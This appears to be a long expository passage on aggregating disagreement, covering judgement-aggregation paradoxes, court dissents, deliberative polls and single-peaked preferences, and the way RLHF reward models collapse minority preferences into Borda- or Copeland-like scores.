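A third method is to accept only statements with a large majority. Let k be the size of the largest set of statements that clash together but stop clashing if any one is removed. List shows that the group's judgements stay consistent if each accepted statement needs more than (k − 1)/k of the votes. In the contract case k is 3, so a statement needs more than two-thirds of the votes, or at least 67 in a group of 100. At most 33 people then fail to support each accepted statement, so for any three accepted statements, at most 99 people fail to support one or more of them. At least one person therefore supports all three, and if each person's judgements are consistent, the three statements cannot clash.

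Up to 33 people can disagree with an accepted statement without the result showing it, and 34 can keep a statement out. When a statement is kept out, the result does not show whether more people accepted or rejected it. Another problem arises if the group adds whatever follows from the statements it has accepted. Sixty-seven people may accept p and 67 may accept q while only 34 accept both. If the group then adds "p and q", it adopts a statement that 66 of its members reject.

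With three judges, any threshold above two-thirds requires unanimity, so the court would make no finding on the contract, the breach or liability. If a claim fails whenever the court makes no finding, the defendant wins by default.

A group can also accept an incomplete set and list only what everyone accepts. The judges could publish the legal test for liability and nothing about this defendant. The employees could publish their refusal to give up the pay rise, but none of the points for or against it. No member has to endorse anything they reject. As with Weymark's partial rankings, though, readers can't tell whether a gap reflects one objector or half the group. List reports that, for many sets of linked statements, oligarchies are again the only rules that meet the usual conditions if the group's judgements may be incomplete but must still include everything that follows from them. List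 and Pettit doubt that many groups could work this way, because their members would seldom agree on enough for the group to act.

Some rules instead compromise by choosing the consistent set of judgements that differs from the members' own sets on the fewest points in total. In the contract case, this produces a three-way tie. Allen's, Baker's and Clark's positions each differ from the other two on four points in total, and the only other consistent option, rejecting everything, differs from the three judges' positions on five. A tie-break would therefore adopt one judge's opinion in full and discard the other two.

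### Dissenting opinions

Courts in many countries handle disagreement by separating the order from the reasons. The court issues one order, which binds the parties. A judge who would have decided differently can publish a dissent, and one who supports the result on other grounds can publish a concurrence.

Suppose the three judges vote on liability and the defendant wins two to one. If Clark alone writes separately, readers may assume that Allen and Baker agreed about why the claim failed. If all three write, readers can reconstruct the table and see that Clark, the only dissenter, was in the majority on both the contract and the breach. The theorem doesn't prevent the court from publishing all three opinions, because they don't have to form one consistent set. But the court still has no majority for any ground of its decision, so a later court gets a result without a rule to apply.

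A dissent can also matter long after the case is over. Justice John Marshall Harlan was the only member of the United States Supreme Court to dissent in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), which upheld racially segregated railway carriages. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Court unanimously held segregated public schools unconstitutional. In 1942, the Court held that states need not always provide lawyers for poor defendants facing serious charges. Justice Hugo Black dissented, and in 1963 he wrote the opinion that overruled that decision. Legislatures sometimes respond to dissents too. In her 2007 dissent in a pay discrimination case, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg called on Congress to change the law, which it did in 2009.

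These cases show that a published dissent can preserve an argument until others are ready to adopt it. They are poor evidence of how often that happens, because people mostly remember the dissents that were later vindicated. How much the dissents contributed is also hard to tell, since the opinion in *Brown*, for example, did not cite Harlan's dissent.

The main objection to publishing dissents is that visible division weakens a court's authority. Chief Justice Earl Warren expected resistance to *Brown*, so he worked to make the decision unanimous. The Court of Justice of the European Union goes further and publishes a single judgment with no dissents. But when a court forbids dissents, readers can't tell whether the judges agreed. *Brown* carried weight partly because any of the nine justices could have dissented.

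Another defence of the European rule seems to me harder to answer. Governments appoint the judges for renewable six-year terms, and secrecy protects a judge from a government that might punish an unwelcome vote. Unsigned dissents would reduce that risk, although people who know the judges might guess who wrote them.

Dissents also take time. Someone has to write them, the majority may have to answer them, and lawyers have to work out which parts of a long decision are binding. Judges can save time by dissenting only when the point matters, but then readers can't tell a judge who agrees from one who disagrees but decides that a dissent isn't worth the effort.

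### Choosing principles for an AI system one at a time

In a training method called constitutional AI, people write a list of principles that a language model uses to criticise and compare answers. Conitzer and colleagues cite List and Pettit's result as a warning that naively combining people's judgements can produce logically inconsistent conclusions.

For example, suppose a group votes on three statements: (1) an AI system should respect users' decisions about their own health; (2) if it should respect those decisions, it should help a user plan a week-long fast; and (3) it should help plan the fast. A third of the voters accept all three, a third accept only the first, and a third accept only the second. Majorities then accept the first two statements but reject the third, which follows from them.

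The best-documented real exercise used a more demanding rule. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked 1,002 American adults to propose principles and vote on them one at a time. Software sorted the voters into two opinion groups. Each statement's score was the estimated rate of agreement in one group multiplied by the estimated rate in the other. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in the constitution the AI company Anthropic was already using. The effective cut-off was 0.723.

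*Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) is therefore not quite right to describe this as selection by majority vote, although its complaint that substantial minorities disagreed with the choices still has force. Neither share can exceed 1, so at least 72.3 percent of each group must have agreed with every selected statement. Because that is above two-thirds, no three selected statements could have clashed in the way the judges' findings did if everyone had voted consistently on every statement.

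That protection was accidental, since the researchers chose the cut-off to match the length of the existing constitution. It was also incomplete, because participants cast an average of only 34 votes each on the 275 statements left after moderation. Different people therefore judged different statements, and perhaps nobody supported every statement in a set that conflicted.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that participants proposed both that AI should accept people of every race, age, religion and sexual orientation and that it should not be trained on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. These proposals are in tension, but they do not form a discursive dilemma, because one person could accept both. Proposals also did not necessarily reach the final list.

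When a constitution does include conflicting principles, the conflict is left to the process that applies them. Conitzer and colleagues describe a stage of training that repeatedly draws a principle and has the model revise its answer to fit it. The draw can therefore determine which side of a disagreement shapes a particular revision, and the constitution doesn't record which side that was.

The constitution also doesn't show how many people opposed each principle. A principle could have been included even if more than a quarter of one group did not agree with it, provided the other group was nearly unanimous. Huang and colleagues did release the anonymised votes, so a determined reader can recover the disagreement from the data. They also mention that they could have kept every statement with its vote counts and used the better-supported ones more often, which would have carried some of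 the disagreement into training.

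## What deliberative polling does to disagreement

The 1,002 Americans who helped choose principles for an AI system voted on statements one by one, without discussing them. Some of their disagreement may have come from never hearing the other side's reasons. In a deliberative poll, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues developed, researchers survey a random sample, let its members study and discuss an issue, and then survey them again. The results show how much disagreement remains after the discussion and what form it takes.

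### From the first questionnaire to the second

The organisers interview a random sample of the public and invite its members to spend a weekend together. According to List, 130 to 350 people usually take part. Before the event, everyone receives a briefing that sets out arguments for and against each policy. The organisers then assign people at random to small groups. Trained moderators try to get everyone to speak and to stop anyone from dominating, but they don't steer the group towards an option or towards agreement. Each group prepares questions and puts them to panels of experts and policy makers with competing views. At the end, participants answer the interview questions again.

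Organizers of a deliberative poll don't ask participants for a joint verdict, so the result is a distribution of opinions in which readers can see the size of every minority. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) reports the final first choices in a poll for SWEPCO, a Texas electricity company. Energy conservation had 115 supporters, new wind or solar plants 65, new fossil-fuel plants 29, and buying power from elsewhere 15.

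The method still misses some dissent. If one percent of the public holds a view, a random sample of 132 people has about a 27 percent chance of including nobody who holds it. The organisers also choose the options, so a participant who wants something else can't register it in the ranking.

### America in One Room

In September 2019, a poll called America in One Room brought 523 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A comparison group that did not attend answered the same poll questions before and after the event, so researchers could separate its effect from that of the news.

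Fishkin and three colleagues reported in the *American Political Science Review* in 2021 that the participants' policy views became much less polarised by party, and that Democrats and Republicans felt less hostile towards each other afterwards. Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, reused the data to score people from left to right by their policy views, and found no significant change in the comparison group's scores.

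The comparison group is good evidence that attending made a difference, but it doesn't show whether the briefing, the small groups or the experts were responsible. The poll also reduced some of the disagreement it measured without hiding the rest, because the second questionnaire still recorded the people who hadn't changed their views.

### Preferences along one line

People can remain just as divided about what to do even as their rankings fit together better. Researchers measure that fit using single-peaked preferences, where the options lie on one line and each person likes them less as they move away from that person's favourite in either direction. *Single-Peaked Opinion Updates* (2022) gives an exact test. For any three options in order along the line, starting from either end, anyone who prefers the first to the second must also prefer the second to the third.

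Suppose the options are coal, gas and wind power, ordered from cheap and dirty to clean and expensive. To pass the test, someone who prefers coal to gas must also prefer gas to wind. Someone whose favourite is gas may put either of the others second. Only the two rankings that put gas last fail.

In 1948, the economist Duncan Black showed why single-peaked preferences prevent majority cycles. Suppose an odd number of people have such preferences on the same line, and let M be the median of their favourite options. Everyone whose favourite is M or lies to its right prefers M to any option on its left, and those people form a majority. The same argument works in the other direction, so M beats every other option and is the Condorcet winner.

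After M is removed, preferences over the remaining options are still single-peaked, so by the same reasoning one of those options beats all the others. Repeating this produces a complete ranking with no cycle.

In a large group, a few people will nearly always have rankings that don't fit, so researchers look for the line that fits the most people. If it fits m of n people, the group's proximity to single-peakedness is S = m/n.

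S can't fall to zero. We can build a single-peaked ranking from the bottom up by putting one end of the line last, then one end of what remains second to last, and so on. With k options, this involves k − 1 choices between two ends, so 2ᵏ⁻¹ of the k! strict rankings fit any given line. By symmetry, each ranking also fits that share of all possible lines. Averaged over all the lines, the share of people who fit is therefore 2ᵏ⁻¹/k!, and the best line must do at least that well:

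S ≥ 2ᵏ⁻¹ / k!

The minimum share of people whose rankings fit the best line is 2/3 for three options, 1/3 for four and 2/15 for five. Condorcet's three equal groups are at that minimum. The line A, B, C fits the 33 people who rank A over B over C and the 33 who rank B over C over A, but not the 33 who rank C over A over B, and no other line fits more people.

List and colleagues generated a million random profiles with three options and found that a Condorcet winner was more likely the higher S was. But a high S doesn't guarantee one. Suppose 49 people rank A over B over C, 49 rank B over C over A, and two rank C over A over B. S is 0.98, but A beats B by 51 to 49, B beats C by 98 to 2, and C beats A by 51 to 49.

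### Thirteen issues in nine polls

List and colleagues measured S before and after nine deliberative polls, which together asked people to rank options on thirteen issues. They expected S to change most on low-salience issues, which had received little public attention, because they thought people had already done much of their deliberating about prominent issues at home and at work.

They also measured how far people agreed on a favourite by squaring the share of people who favoured each option and adding up the squares. This sum is the chance that two people picked at random (possibly the same person twice) share a favourite. The table gives both measures, with averages for the electricity polls.

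| Issue | Salience | S before | S after | Shared favourite before | Shared favourite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity policies, six Texas polls | Low | 0.481 | 0.598 | 0.465 | 0.362 |
| Sharing tax revenue between towns, New Haven | Low | 0.515 | 0.803 | 0.318 | 0.308 |
| Goals for electricity supply, three Texas polls | Moderate | 0.308 | 0.424 | 0.280 | 0.275 |
| Airport service, New Haven | High | 0.773 | 0.811 | 0.553 | 0.501 |
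| Head of state, Australia | High | 0.828 | 0.776 | 0.385 | 0.475 |
| Future of the monarchy, Britain | High | 0.651 | 0.647 | 0.482 | 0.487 |

Across all thirteen issues, S rose by 0.101 on average. It rose by 0.134 on the ten issues of low or moderate salience and fell by 0.006 on the three of high salience. The high-salience issues had only three options each, so S had a higher minimum and less room to rise, but adjusting for the minimum didn't change the pattern. The change in S on nine of the thirteen issues would be statistically significant by the usual test, but that test assumes a normal distribution, and the true sampling distribution of S is unknown.

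Agreement on a favourite, by contrast, rose on only four of the thirteen issues and fell by 0.046 on average. Before the SWEPCO event, 69 percent of the people who named a single favourite chose new wind or solar plants, and 17 percent chose conservation. Afterwards, the shares were 29 and 51 percent, and support for fossil fuels had also grown. A survey taken only before the event would have suggested far more agreement than people had after learning about the subject.

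In the same poll, S could have risen simply because more people had formed a definite ranking. S counts all 232 participants, but only 149 of them named a single favourite at the start, compared with 224 at the end. If everyone who fitted the line had a single favourite, the share of people with a single favourite who fitted it fell from 63 percent (94 of 149) to 58 percent (129 of 224). On the same assumption, the share also fell slightly in three of the other five polls on electricity policy, but it rose from 57 to 82 percent in the New Haven poll on tax revenue. People with tied favourites may also have counted as fitting the line, so this calculation raises a doubt about S but doesn't settle it.

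List and colleagues found a Condorcet winner on all thirteen issues both before and after deliberation, although the winner changed on eight of them. None of these polls removed a majority cycle from the top of a ranking, so their evidence that deliberation prevents cycles is indirect. Deliberation tends to raise S, and in their simulations cycles are rarer when S is high.

### Who changed, and when

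S could rise without much thought if people copied the rankings of politicians they liked. To test for this, List and colleagues split the participants by how well they answered factual questions at the end. They had suitable questions for ten of the thirteen issues. Among the better-informed participants, S rose on every one of those ten issues, by an average of 0.147, compared with an average of 0.052 among the others.

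We would expect that pattern if learning organises people's preferences. However, nobody assigned participants to learn more or less, so those who ended up well informed may have differed from the start. They may also have been better at recognising which rankings went with which party. The split therefore makes blind copying less plausible, but it doesn't rule out informed copying.

The Australian poll, held before the 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, shows how S can fall while people are learning. Participants ranked a president elected directly by the people, a president appointed by parliament, and keeping the Queen. Before deliberating, the line that fitted most people had the directly elected president in the middle, but afterwards the appointed president took that place. Many of the less-informed participants still had rankings that fitted the old line, and S among them fell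 from 0.860 to 0.682. Among the better informed, it rose from 0.793 to 0.878.

The number of participants whose favourite was the appointed president, the option on the referendum ballot, rose from 69 to 209. The researchers also questioned again 227 people who had been interviewed at the start but didn't attend. This group's Condorcet winner was still the directly elected president, as it was in a separate national sample of 3,439 people surveyed just after the referendum. About 55 percent of Australian voters rejected the proposal. The participants' final opinions are evidence of what Australians might have concluded after a weekend of study, but presenting them as the public's own view would have hidden the majority's opposition to the proposal.

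In New Haven, the researchers also varied the order of topics. Half of the participants discussed the airport first and tax revenue second, and the other half did the reverse. In each half, most or all of the rise in S on tax revenue came around the time that half discussed it. This is better evidence of cause than the split by knowledge, because the researchers controlled the timing. The briefing papers or conversations at home are therefore unlikely to have produced most of the effect. However, the evidence concerns only one issue and 132 people, and there was little change on the airport.

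### What people must share to share a dimension

The usual explanation for a rise in S is that people come to agree on what they disagree about. List calls this meta-agreement and divides it into three steps. First, people settle on a common dimension, such as the trade-off between cost and the environment. Next, they agree where each option lies on it, for example, coal at the cheap end, wind at the clean end and gas between them. Finally, each person picks a favourite position and ranks the other options by their distance from it.

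Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, argue that this requires much more of people than it seems to. If everyone cares only about productivity, wants more of it, and agrees on which options are more productive, they will all rank the options the same way. To keep disagreeing along one line, they need two opposed values, such as productivity and fairness. They must also agree that these are the right two values and that more of one means less of the other.

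The second step also requires everyone to mean the same thing by "fair" and "productive" and to expect the same results from each policy. Ranking the options by fairness must also give the exact reverse of ranking them by productivity. Otherwise one person may be using a line based on fairness while another uses a different line based on productivity. Much political argument is about these matters. For instance, people who all favour gender equality can disagree about what it means and whether mandatory maternity leave promotes it.

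By the third step, someone whose ranking still doesn't fit the line looks irrational, because they have apparently accepted the dimension and the facts. Ottonelli and Porello find this charge unfair, because the participants had often agreed only on words, and the difference in meaning emerged when they ranked the options. They conclude that agreeing on a dimension can be harder than agreeing on a ranking. For example, people with different ideas of equality can all support gender quotas for different reasons.

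This is a serious objection to meta-agreement as an ideal, but a weaker one to the poll results, because S can rise a long way without anything close to unanimity. Ottonelli and Porello deny that agreement on a dimension is a plausible or attractive way to make preferences more single-peaked, but they don't deny that deliberation can have this effect.

Their concern matters most for the people who don't fit the line. After deliberation in New Haven, the best line for the tax question ran from full local control to compulsory sharing, and it fitted 106 of the 132 participants. Some of the other 26 may have been undecided between options, but others may have seen a different issue. A report that described the debate as a choice between more and less compulsion would leave out their disagreement. Publishing S would at least show how many people the description didn't fit.

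### Aldred's objection and the replies

The economist Jonathan Aldred raised a simpler problem, which Ottonelli and Porello illustrate with hair. People may agree to judge hair by colour, but colours have no natural order. Length does have an order, yet someone may like very short and very long hair and dislike anything in between. The same could happen with the New Haven airport, where the options were to end passenger service, keep it as it was, or expand it. A resident who thought the airport could cover its costs only by growing might rank expanding the service first, ending it second, and keeping it as it was last.

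This resident is probably judging the options by cost, which is a different dimension. If so, agreeing on an order of the options isn't enough, because people must also agree to judge the options by that order alone.

Aldred also argued that single-peakedness is too strong a requirement because many issues have more than one dimension. List replies that weaker conditions also prevent cycles. Sen's condition requires that any three options include one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks in the middle, or one that nobody ranks last among the three. It doesn't require a shared line. Scott Feld and Bernard Grofman found a condition on the majority's preferences as a whole, under which the majority ranking is single-peaked on one line even though individuals' rankings needn't be. List admits that it is harder to explain why deliberation would produce these weaker patterns.

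Another reply is that people can build a shared line where none existed, without all agreeing on what it means. S rose in all nine of the Texas comparisons, although goals such as creating jobs and avoiding power cuts have no obvious order. List and colleagues suggest that some participants construct a dimension by weighing reasons together. Others may adopt rankings typical of politicians they identify with, and if the politicians' rankings fit a line, so will theirs. Participants who do this need not meet most of Ottonelli and Porello's demands. But it also makes a single-peaked result less impressive, since the order may come from party leaders rather than the participants' own reasoning.

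### A model of persuasion without a shared dimension

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (Rafiee Rad and Roy, 2021) uses computer simulations to study deliberation without assuming that people agree on a dimension. In its model, as Sahrani explains it, one person announces a ranking, and everyone else moves to a ranking that balances their own against the one they just heard. A round ends when everyone has announced a ranking.

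Suppose a person currently holds ranking r and hears ranking s. They move to the ranking r′ that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

√( b · d(r, r′)² + (1 − b) · d(s, r′)² )

Here d is the distance between two rankings, and b is the person's bias towards their own opinion, from 0 (no bias) to 1 (complete stubbornness). One simple way to measure distance is to count the pairs of options that the two rankings order differently.

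Suppose one of the sixty people in the running example, who rank A over B over C over D, hears someone announce C over B over A over D. The two rankings disagree on three pairs. The listener chooses the option with the lowest value. If b is 0.75, keeping the original ranking gives 1.5, reversing one pair gives about 1.32, and reversing two gives about 1.80, so the listener reverses one pair. If b is 0.9, keeping the original ranking gives the lowest value, so the listener keeps it.

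The listener who reverses one pair may end up ranking B over A over C, or A over C over B, with D still below all three. The formula doesn't distinguish between these rankings, but only the first fits the line A, B, C. So someone who moves part of the way towards an opponent can stop fitting a line that both of them fitted at the start.

Rafiee Rad and Roy found that deliberation tended to bring groups closer to single-plateaued preferences, which are like single-peaked ones but allow several adjacent options to tie as favourites. They argue that this pattern is the one that matters when people can express indifference, and that the usual argument from a shared dimension doesn't extend to it. But when people were strongly biased towards their own opinions, deliberation tended to create irrational group preferences rather than remove them.

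People in these simulations react only to rankings, never to reasons, so the results can't show how often real discussions go wrong. They do show that preferences can become more coherent without people understanding the issue in the same way. They also undermine the idea that discussion must make majority preferences more coherent. In a different model, built by Sahrani, people also revise their beliefs about where candidates stand on several policies. Deliberation that brought those beliefs together reduced cycles and raised S, as List's explanation predicts.

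### When one line is not enough

Deliberation may convince people that an issue has two dimensions where they had seen only one. This can improve their understanding and still make majority voting less stable. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat are setting a town's health and school budgets, in millions above or below current levels. Ann wants no change, Bob wants 6 more for health, and Cat wants 6 more for schools. Each prefers the proposal with the smaller squared distance from their ideal.

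| Proposal (health, schools) | Ann | Bob | Cat | Who prefers it to the proposal above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+2, +2) | 8 | 20 | 20 | |
| (+2, −1) | 5 | 17 | 53 | Ann and Bob |
| (+6, +4) | 52 | 16 | 40 | Bob and Cat |
| (−5, +4) | 41 | 137 | 29 | Ann and Cat |

After three majority votes, the town cuts health by 5 and gives schools 4 more. All three people like this less than the proposal they started with. A fourth vote could unanimously return them to it, completing a cycle.

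In the 1970s, Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield proved that this is a general problem. When people judge proposals by their distance from an ideal point in two or more dimensions, a majority can usually find an alternative it prefers to any given proposal. Exceptions require people's ideal points to balance in a special way, for example by lying in opposite pairs around a central one. McKelvey showed that without this balance, some series of majority votes leads from any proposal to any other, so whoever controls the agenda could in principle lead the group to any outcome. Schofield obtained similar results for a wider class of preferences.

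The theorem assumes a free choice of proposals and sincere voting at every step. A deliberative poll with four fixed options gives an agenda-setter much less room. List also points to research suggesting that cycles are rare in practice, even without deliberation. The theorem does, however, imply that the stability gained by debating everything along one line has a drawback. If Ann, Bob and Cat discussed only total spending, a single line might fit their preferences, but it would not show that Bob and Cat want the money for different things.

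### Unequal influence in discussion

People may change their minds after discussion because they heard a good argument or because they gave way to a confident speaker. In 1997, the political scientist Lynn Sanders argued that deliberation favours people whose education and status lead others to listen to them. If so, a minority could shrink between the two questionnaires because its members had less influence, and the final distribution would still look like considered opinion.

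Alice Siu, who runs deliberative polls with Fishkin, answered this criticism in 2017 with evidence from the polls. She concluded that inequalities in skill and status don't lead to unequal influence when organisers structure the discussion carefully. Features of the method such as random groups, balanced briefings and trained moderators support that conclusion. Participants also answer the final questionnaire individually, so dissenters needn't defend themselves in front of the group.

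Siu's conclusion applies to carefully run events, so it gives little reassurance about a committee or an online forum without those safeguards. Even in a deliberative poll, better-informed participants may not have more influence. Sahrani tried several ways of modelling whom participants trusted in America in One Room. A model based on ego fitted the changes in opinion better than one based on knowledge, which Sahrani takes to suggest that well-informed people aren't necessarily persuasive. This evidence is indirect, because it depends on how well a model reproduces the survey answers, not on a record of who persuaded whom. Publishing the distribution of opinions from before and after the discussion lets readers see which minorities shrank, even if they can't tell why.

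### Sixty against forty on one line

In the running example, sixty people rank A over B over C over D, and forty rank C over B over A over D. Both rankings are single-peaked on the line A, B, C, D, so S is already 1 and majority voting can't produce a cycle. A unanimous group would also have an S of 1, because S measures how well people's rankings fit a common line, not how far apart those people are.

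S does distinguish the two blocs from the scattered group of 100, even though their pairwise votes were identical. In the scattered group, twenty people rank B below both A and C. No line fits more than eighty of the hundred, and S is 0.8.

List and colleagues suggest that when preferences are single-peaked, the winning option can be seen as an attractive compromise because it is the favourite of the person in the middle. Here that person is one of the sixty, so the winner is A, which is at one end of the line and is ranked third by the other forty. B lies between the two camps and is everyone's second choice, but it loses to A by 60 to 40.

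If a deliberative poll found these preferences, its published answers would show that sixty people wanted A, forty wanted C, and the two camps ranked A, B and C in opposite orders. If the organisers reduced the answers to the majority ranking A, B, C, D, nobody could tell from that ranking that forty people had wanted C, however well the hundred had deliberated.

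## How a single learned reward model absorbs disagreement

Anyone who doubts the summary of a deliberative poll can go back and count the answers. AI developers also collect many opinions, by asking people which of two language model responses they prefer. They usually use those opinions to train a reward model, which gives each response a single score, and the rest of the training uses only the scores. People who disagree with the majority affect the scores, but nobody can recover their disagreement from the scores.

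### From comparisons to scores

The standard version of this method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The developer first fits the reward model, then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly.

Most developers fit the scores with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of someone preferring response y to response z depends only on the gap between the two scores, r(y) and r(z):

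P(y over z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Equal scores give a 50 percent chance, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make people's actual choices most probable, which is the same as minimising this loss:

L(r) = Σ log(1 + exp(−(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))))

The sum runs over all the comparisons. In each one, y⁺ is the response the person preferred and y⁻ is the other. A comparison adds little to the loss if the reward model scores y⁺ far above y⁻, and a lot if it scores y⁺ below y⁻.

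In the running example, sixty people rank A over B over C over D, and forty rank C over B over A over D. D loses every comparison, so lowering its score always reduces the loss, and the gap between D and the rest grows without limit. Leaving D out keeps the scores finite. Among the remaining three, 60 percent of people prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C.

To predict 60 percent for one pair, the model needs a gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But gaps add up. If A is 0.41 above B and B is 0.41 above C, then A is 0.81 above C, and the model predicts that 69 percent prefer A to C. No set of scores fits all three shares, so the best fit is a compromise:

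| Comparison | True share | Fitted gap | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 0.27 | 57% |
| B over C | 60% | 0.27 | 57% |
| A over C | 60% | 0.54 | 63% |

### Two blocs that look like one noisy group

In the example, sixty people always choose A over C, and the other forty always choose C. With these scores, the fit treats all 100 as the same rather undecided person, who would choose A about 63 percent of the time if asked repeatedly.

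Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help, because the loss depends only on how many people choose each side of each pair. The scattered group of 100, whose pairwise votes matched those of the two blocs, would produce the same scores. So would 100 people with no settled ranking who picked the majority's side of each pair with 60 percent probability.

Linking each person's answers would distinguish these cases. Suppose 100 people each compare A with B and then B with C. If they form two blocs, 60 choose A and then B, and 40 choose B and then C. If they all answer at random, with a 60 percent chance of choosing the first option each time, we would expect 36 people to choose A and then B, 16 to choose B and then C, and 48 to give a mixed pair of answers. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough, under certain conditions, to work out how many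 people of each type there are, while one is not. But the standard loss adds up comparisons separately, so it ignores the link between a person's answers even when the dataset records who made each choice.

The scores also can't show how much the losing side cares. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that even with only two people and two responses, no method can always recover the average of the people's own scores, however many comparisons it uses. Someone for whom A is 10 points better than C picks A more than 99.99 percent of the time, and so does someone for whom the gap is 20. The comparisons are therefore almost the same whichever of them is in the group, but the average score is very different.

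### Why the scores follow Borda's order

The Borda score of a response is the average share of people who prefer it to another response drawn at random. In the example, it is 0.6 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.4 for C, and the fitted scores put the responses in the same order. Halpern and colleagues prove that the two orders always match in an idealised case, where the developer knows the true share for every pair and can give each response any score.

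Suppose we raise r(y) slightly. The loss then changes in proportion to the average, over all responses z, of the predicted share for y over z minus the true share. If that average were positive, lowering r(y) would reduce the loss, and if it were negative, raising r(y) would. At the best fit it must therefore be zero, which means that

average of P(y over z) = average of σ(r(y) − r(z))

Both averages include y's comparison with itself, which counts as 50 percent. The left side is then the Borda score, apart from a rescaling that doesn't affect the order. For A, the predictions of 57 and 63 percent are both wrong, but their average is the correct 60 percent.

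Let f(t) be the average of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z. The same f applies to every response, and it increases with t. The Borda score of y corresponds to f(r(y)), so one response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher fitted score.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated the voting result for RLHF in 2024, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reproduces their theorem.

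Following Borda's order can overrule a majority, as it did earlier when the forty ranked B over C over A. The Borda scores in that case are 0.7 for B, 0.6 for A and 0.2 for C, and the best-fitting reward for B is about 0.3 higher than the reward for A. The reward model therefore predicts that 58 percent of people prefer B to A, although 60 percent prefer A. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out that RLHF without further restraint selects the response with the highest Borda score, which here is B.

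The method favors consensus options, which can protect a minority from a response they detest. Critics complain that it rewards blandness, because a distinctive answer with strong supporters and strong opponents loses to one that nobody minds.

Real reward models only approximate this. They learn from a small sample of comparisons, and they compute every score from the same parameters, so changing one response's score changes others too. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem about models whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response. Even when everyone prefers one response to another, the fitted model can score the preferred one lower, because the weights that best fit the other comparisons get this one wrong. The theorem doesn't show how common such cases are.

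### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

Developers sometimes have several people judge the same pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues say that the developers of many prominent systems do this deliberately because they regard the minority's choices as noise. Every true share then becomes either 0 or 100 percent, and a response's Borda score becomes the share of its majority contests that it wins. The fitted scores therefore follow Copeland's voting rule instead of Borda's, ranking responses by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote.

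A response that wins every contest would get an infinitely high score, and D would get an infinitely low one. Developers can prevent this by adding a penalty of (λ/2) Σ r(y)² to the loss, where λ is a small positive number. Procaccia and colleagues show that the true average share for y then equals the predicted average share plus λr(y). That sum still rises with r(y), so the penalty doesn't change the order of the responses.

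| How the 100 people rank A, B and C | Order from individual choices (Borda) | Order from majority labels (Copeland) |
|---|---|---|
| All 100: A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 60: A, B, C; 40: C, B, A | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 60: A, B, C; 40: B, C, A | B, A, C | A, B, C |

Copeland's rule ranks a Condorcet winner first whenever there is one. A 51 to 49 victory counts as much as a unanimous one, so the rule favours whatever a majority prefers, however narrowly, and a compromise such as B gains nothing from being the other side's favourite.

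Majority labels also hide more than individual choices do. All three groups in the table produce the same majority labels, so a reward model trained on those labels comes out the same for all three. Training on individual choices at least leaves some hint in the size of the gaps. A gap of 0.27 between A and B is too small for a group that agreed, although it doesn't show whether the group was split or unsure.

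### Near-duplicate responses

A response's Borda score depends on which other responses people compare it with. In the last group in the table, B leads A by 0.7 to 0.6. If the developer adds three reworded copies of A, and people split evenly between A and each copy, A's average falls to 0.54 because it now includes three comparisons at 50 percent. B's average falls to 0.52 because it now includes three more comparisons that B loses by 60 to 40. A moves into first place, though nobody's preferences have changed.

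This is a practical problem because language models usually write the responses that people compare, and they often give the same answer in many wordings. The outcome then depends partly on what the existing model tends to write. If it mostly writes the majority's preferred answer, the extra copies can remove the influence that Borda's method would have given the minority. Someone could also add copies on purpose.

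Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a near-copy of a response hardly changes the existing scores and gives the copy nearly the same score as the original. They prove that standard fitting lacks this property, and they propose weighting each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other. Four versions of A would then share roughly the weight of one. They tested the idea on answers to a single prompt, with language models in place of human judges. Adding copies changed the standard scores much more than the weighted ones.

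The weighting works only if the developer has a good measure of similarity. Two answers can use nearly the same words and still differ on the one point a minority cares about. A measure that treats them as copies would reduce the weight of the answer the minority wanted.

### From a small gap to nearly always A

The last step trains the language model itself. Its policy, written π, is the set of probabilities with which it gives each response y to a prompt x. Training rewards high scores but penalises moving too far from a reference policy, which is the model as it was before this step. (This is a technical term and has nothing to do with a shared reference.) Usually the reference policy is a model that has learned from a large body of text and then from examples of good answers. If training finds the best possible balance, the result is

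π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(β r(y))

The number β sets how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equally often. With the fitted gaps of 0.27, the trained model gives them this often:

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 43% | 33% | 25% |
| 5 | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| 10 | 93% | 6% | under 1% |
| 20 | over 99% | under 1% | under 0.01% |

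When 60 percent of people prefer answer A, strong training produces a model that nearly always answers A. Halpern and colleagues discuss this as preference collapse, in which training amplifies majority views and reduces the variety of responses.

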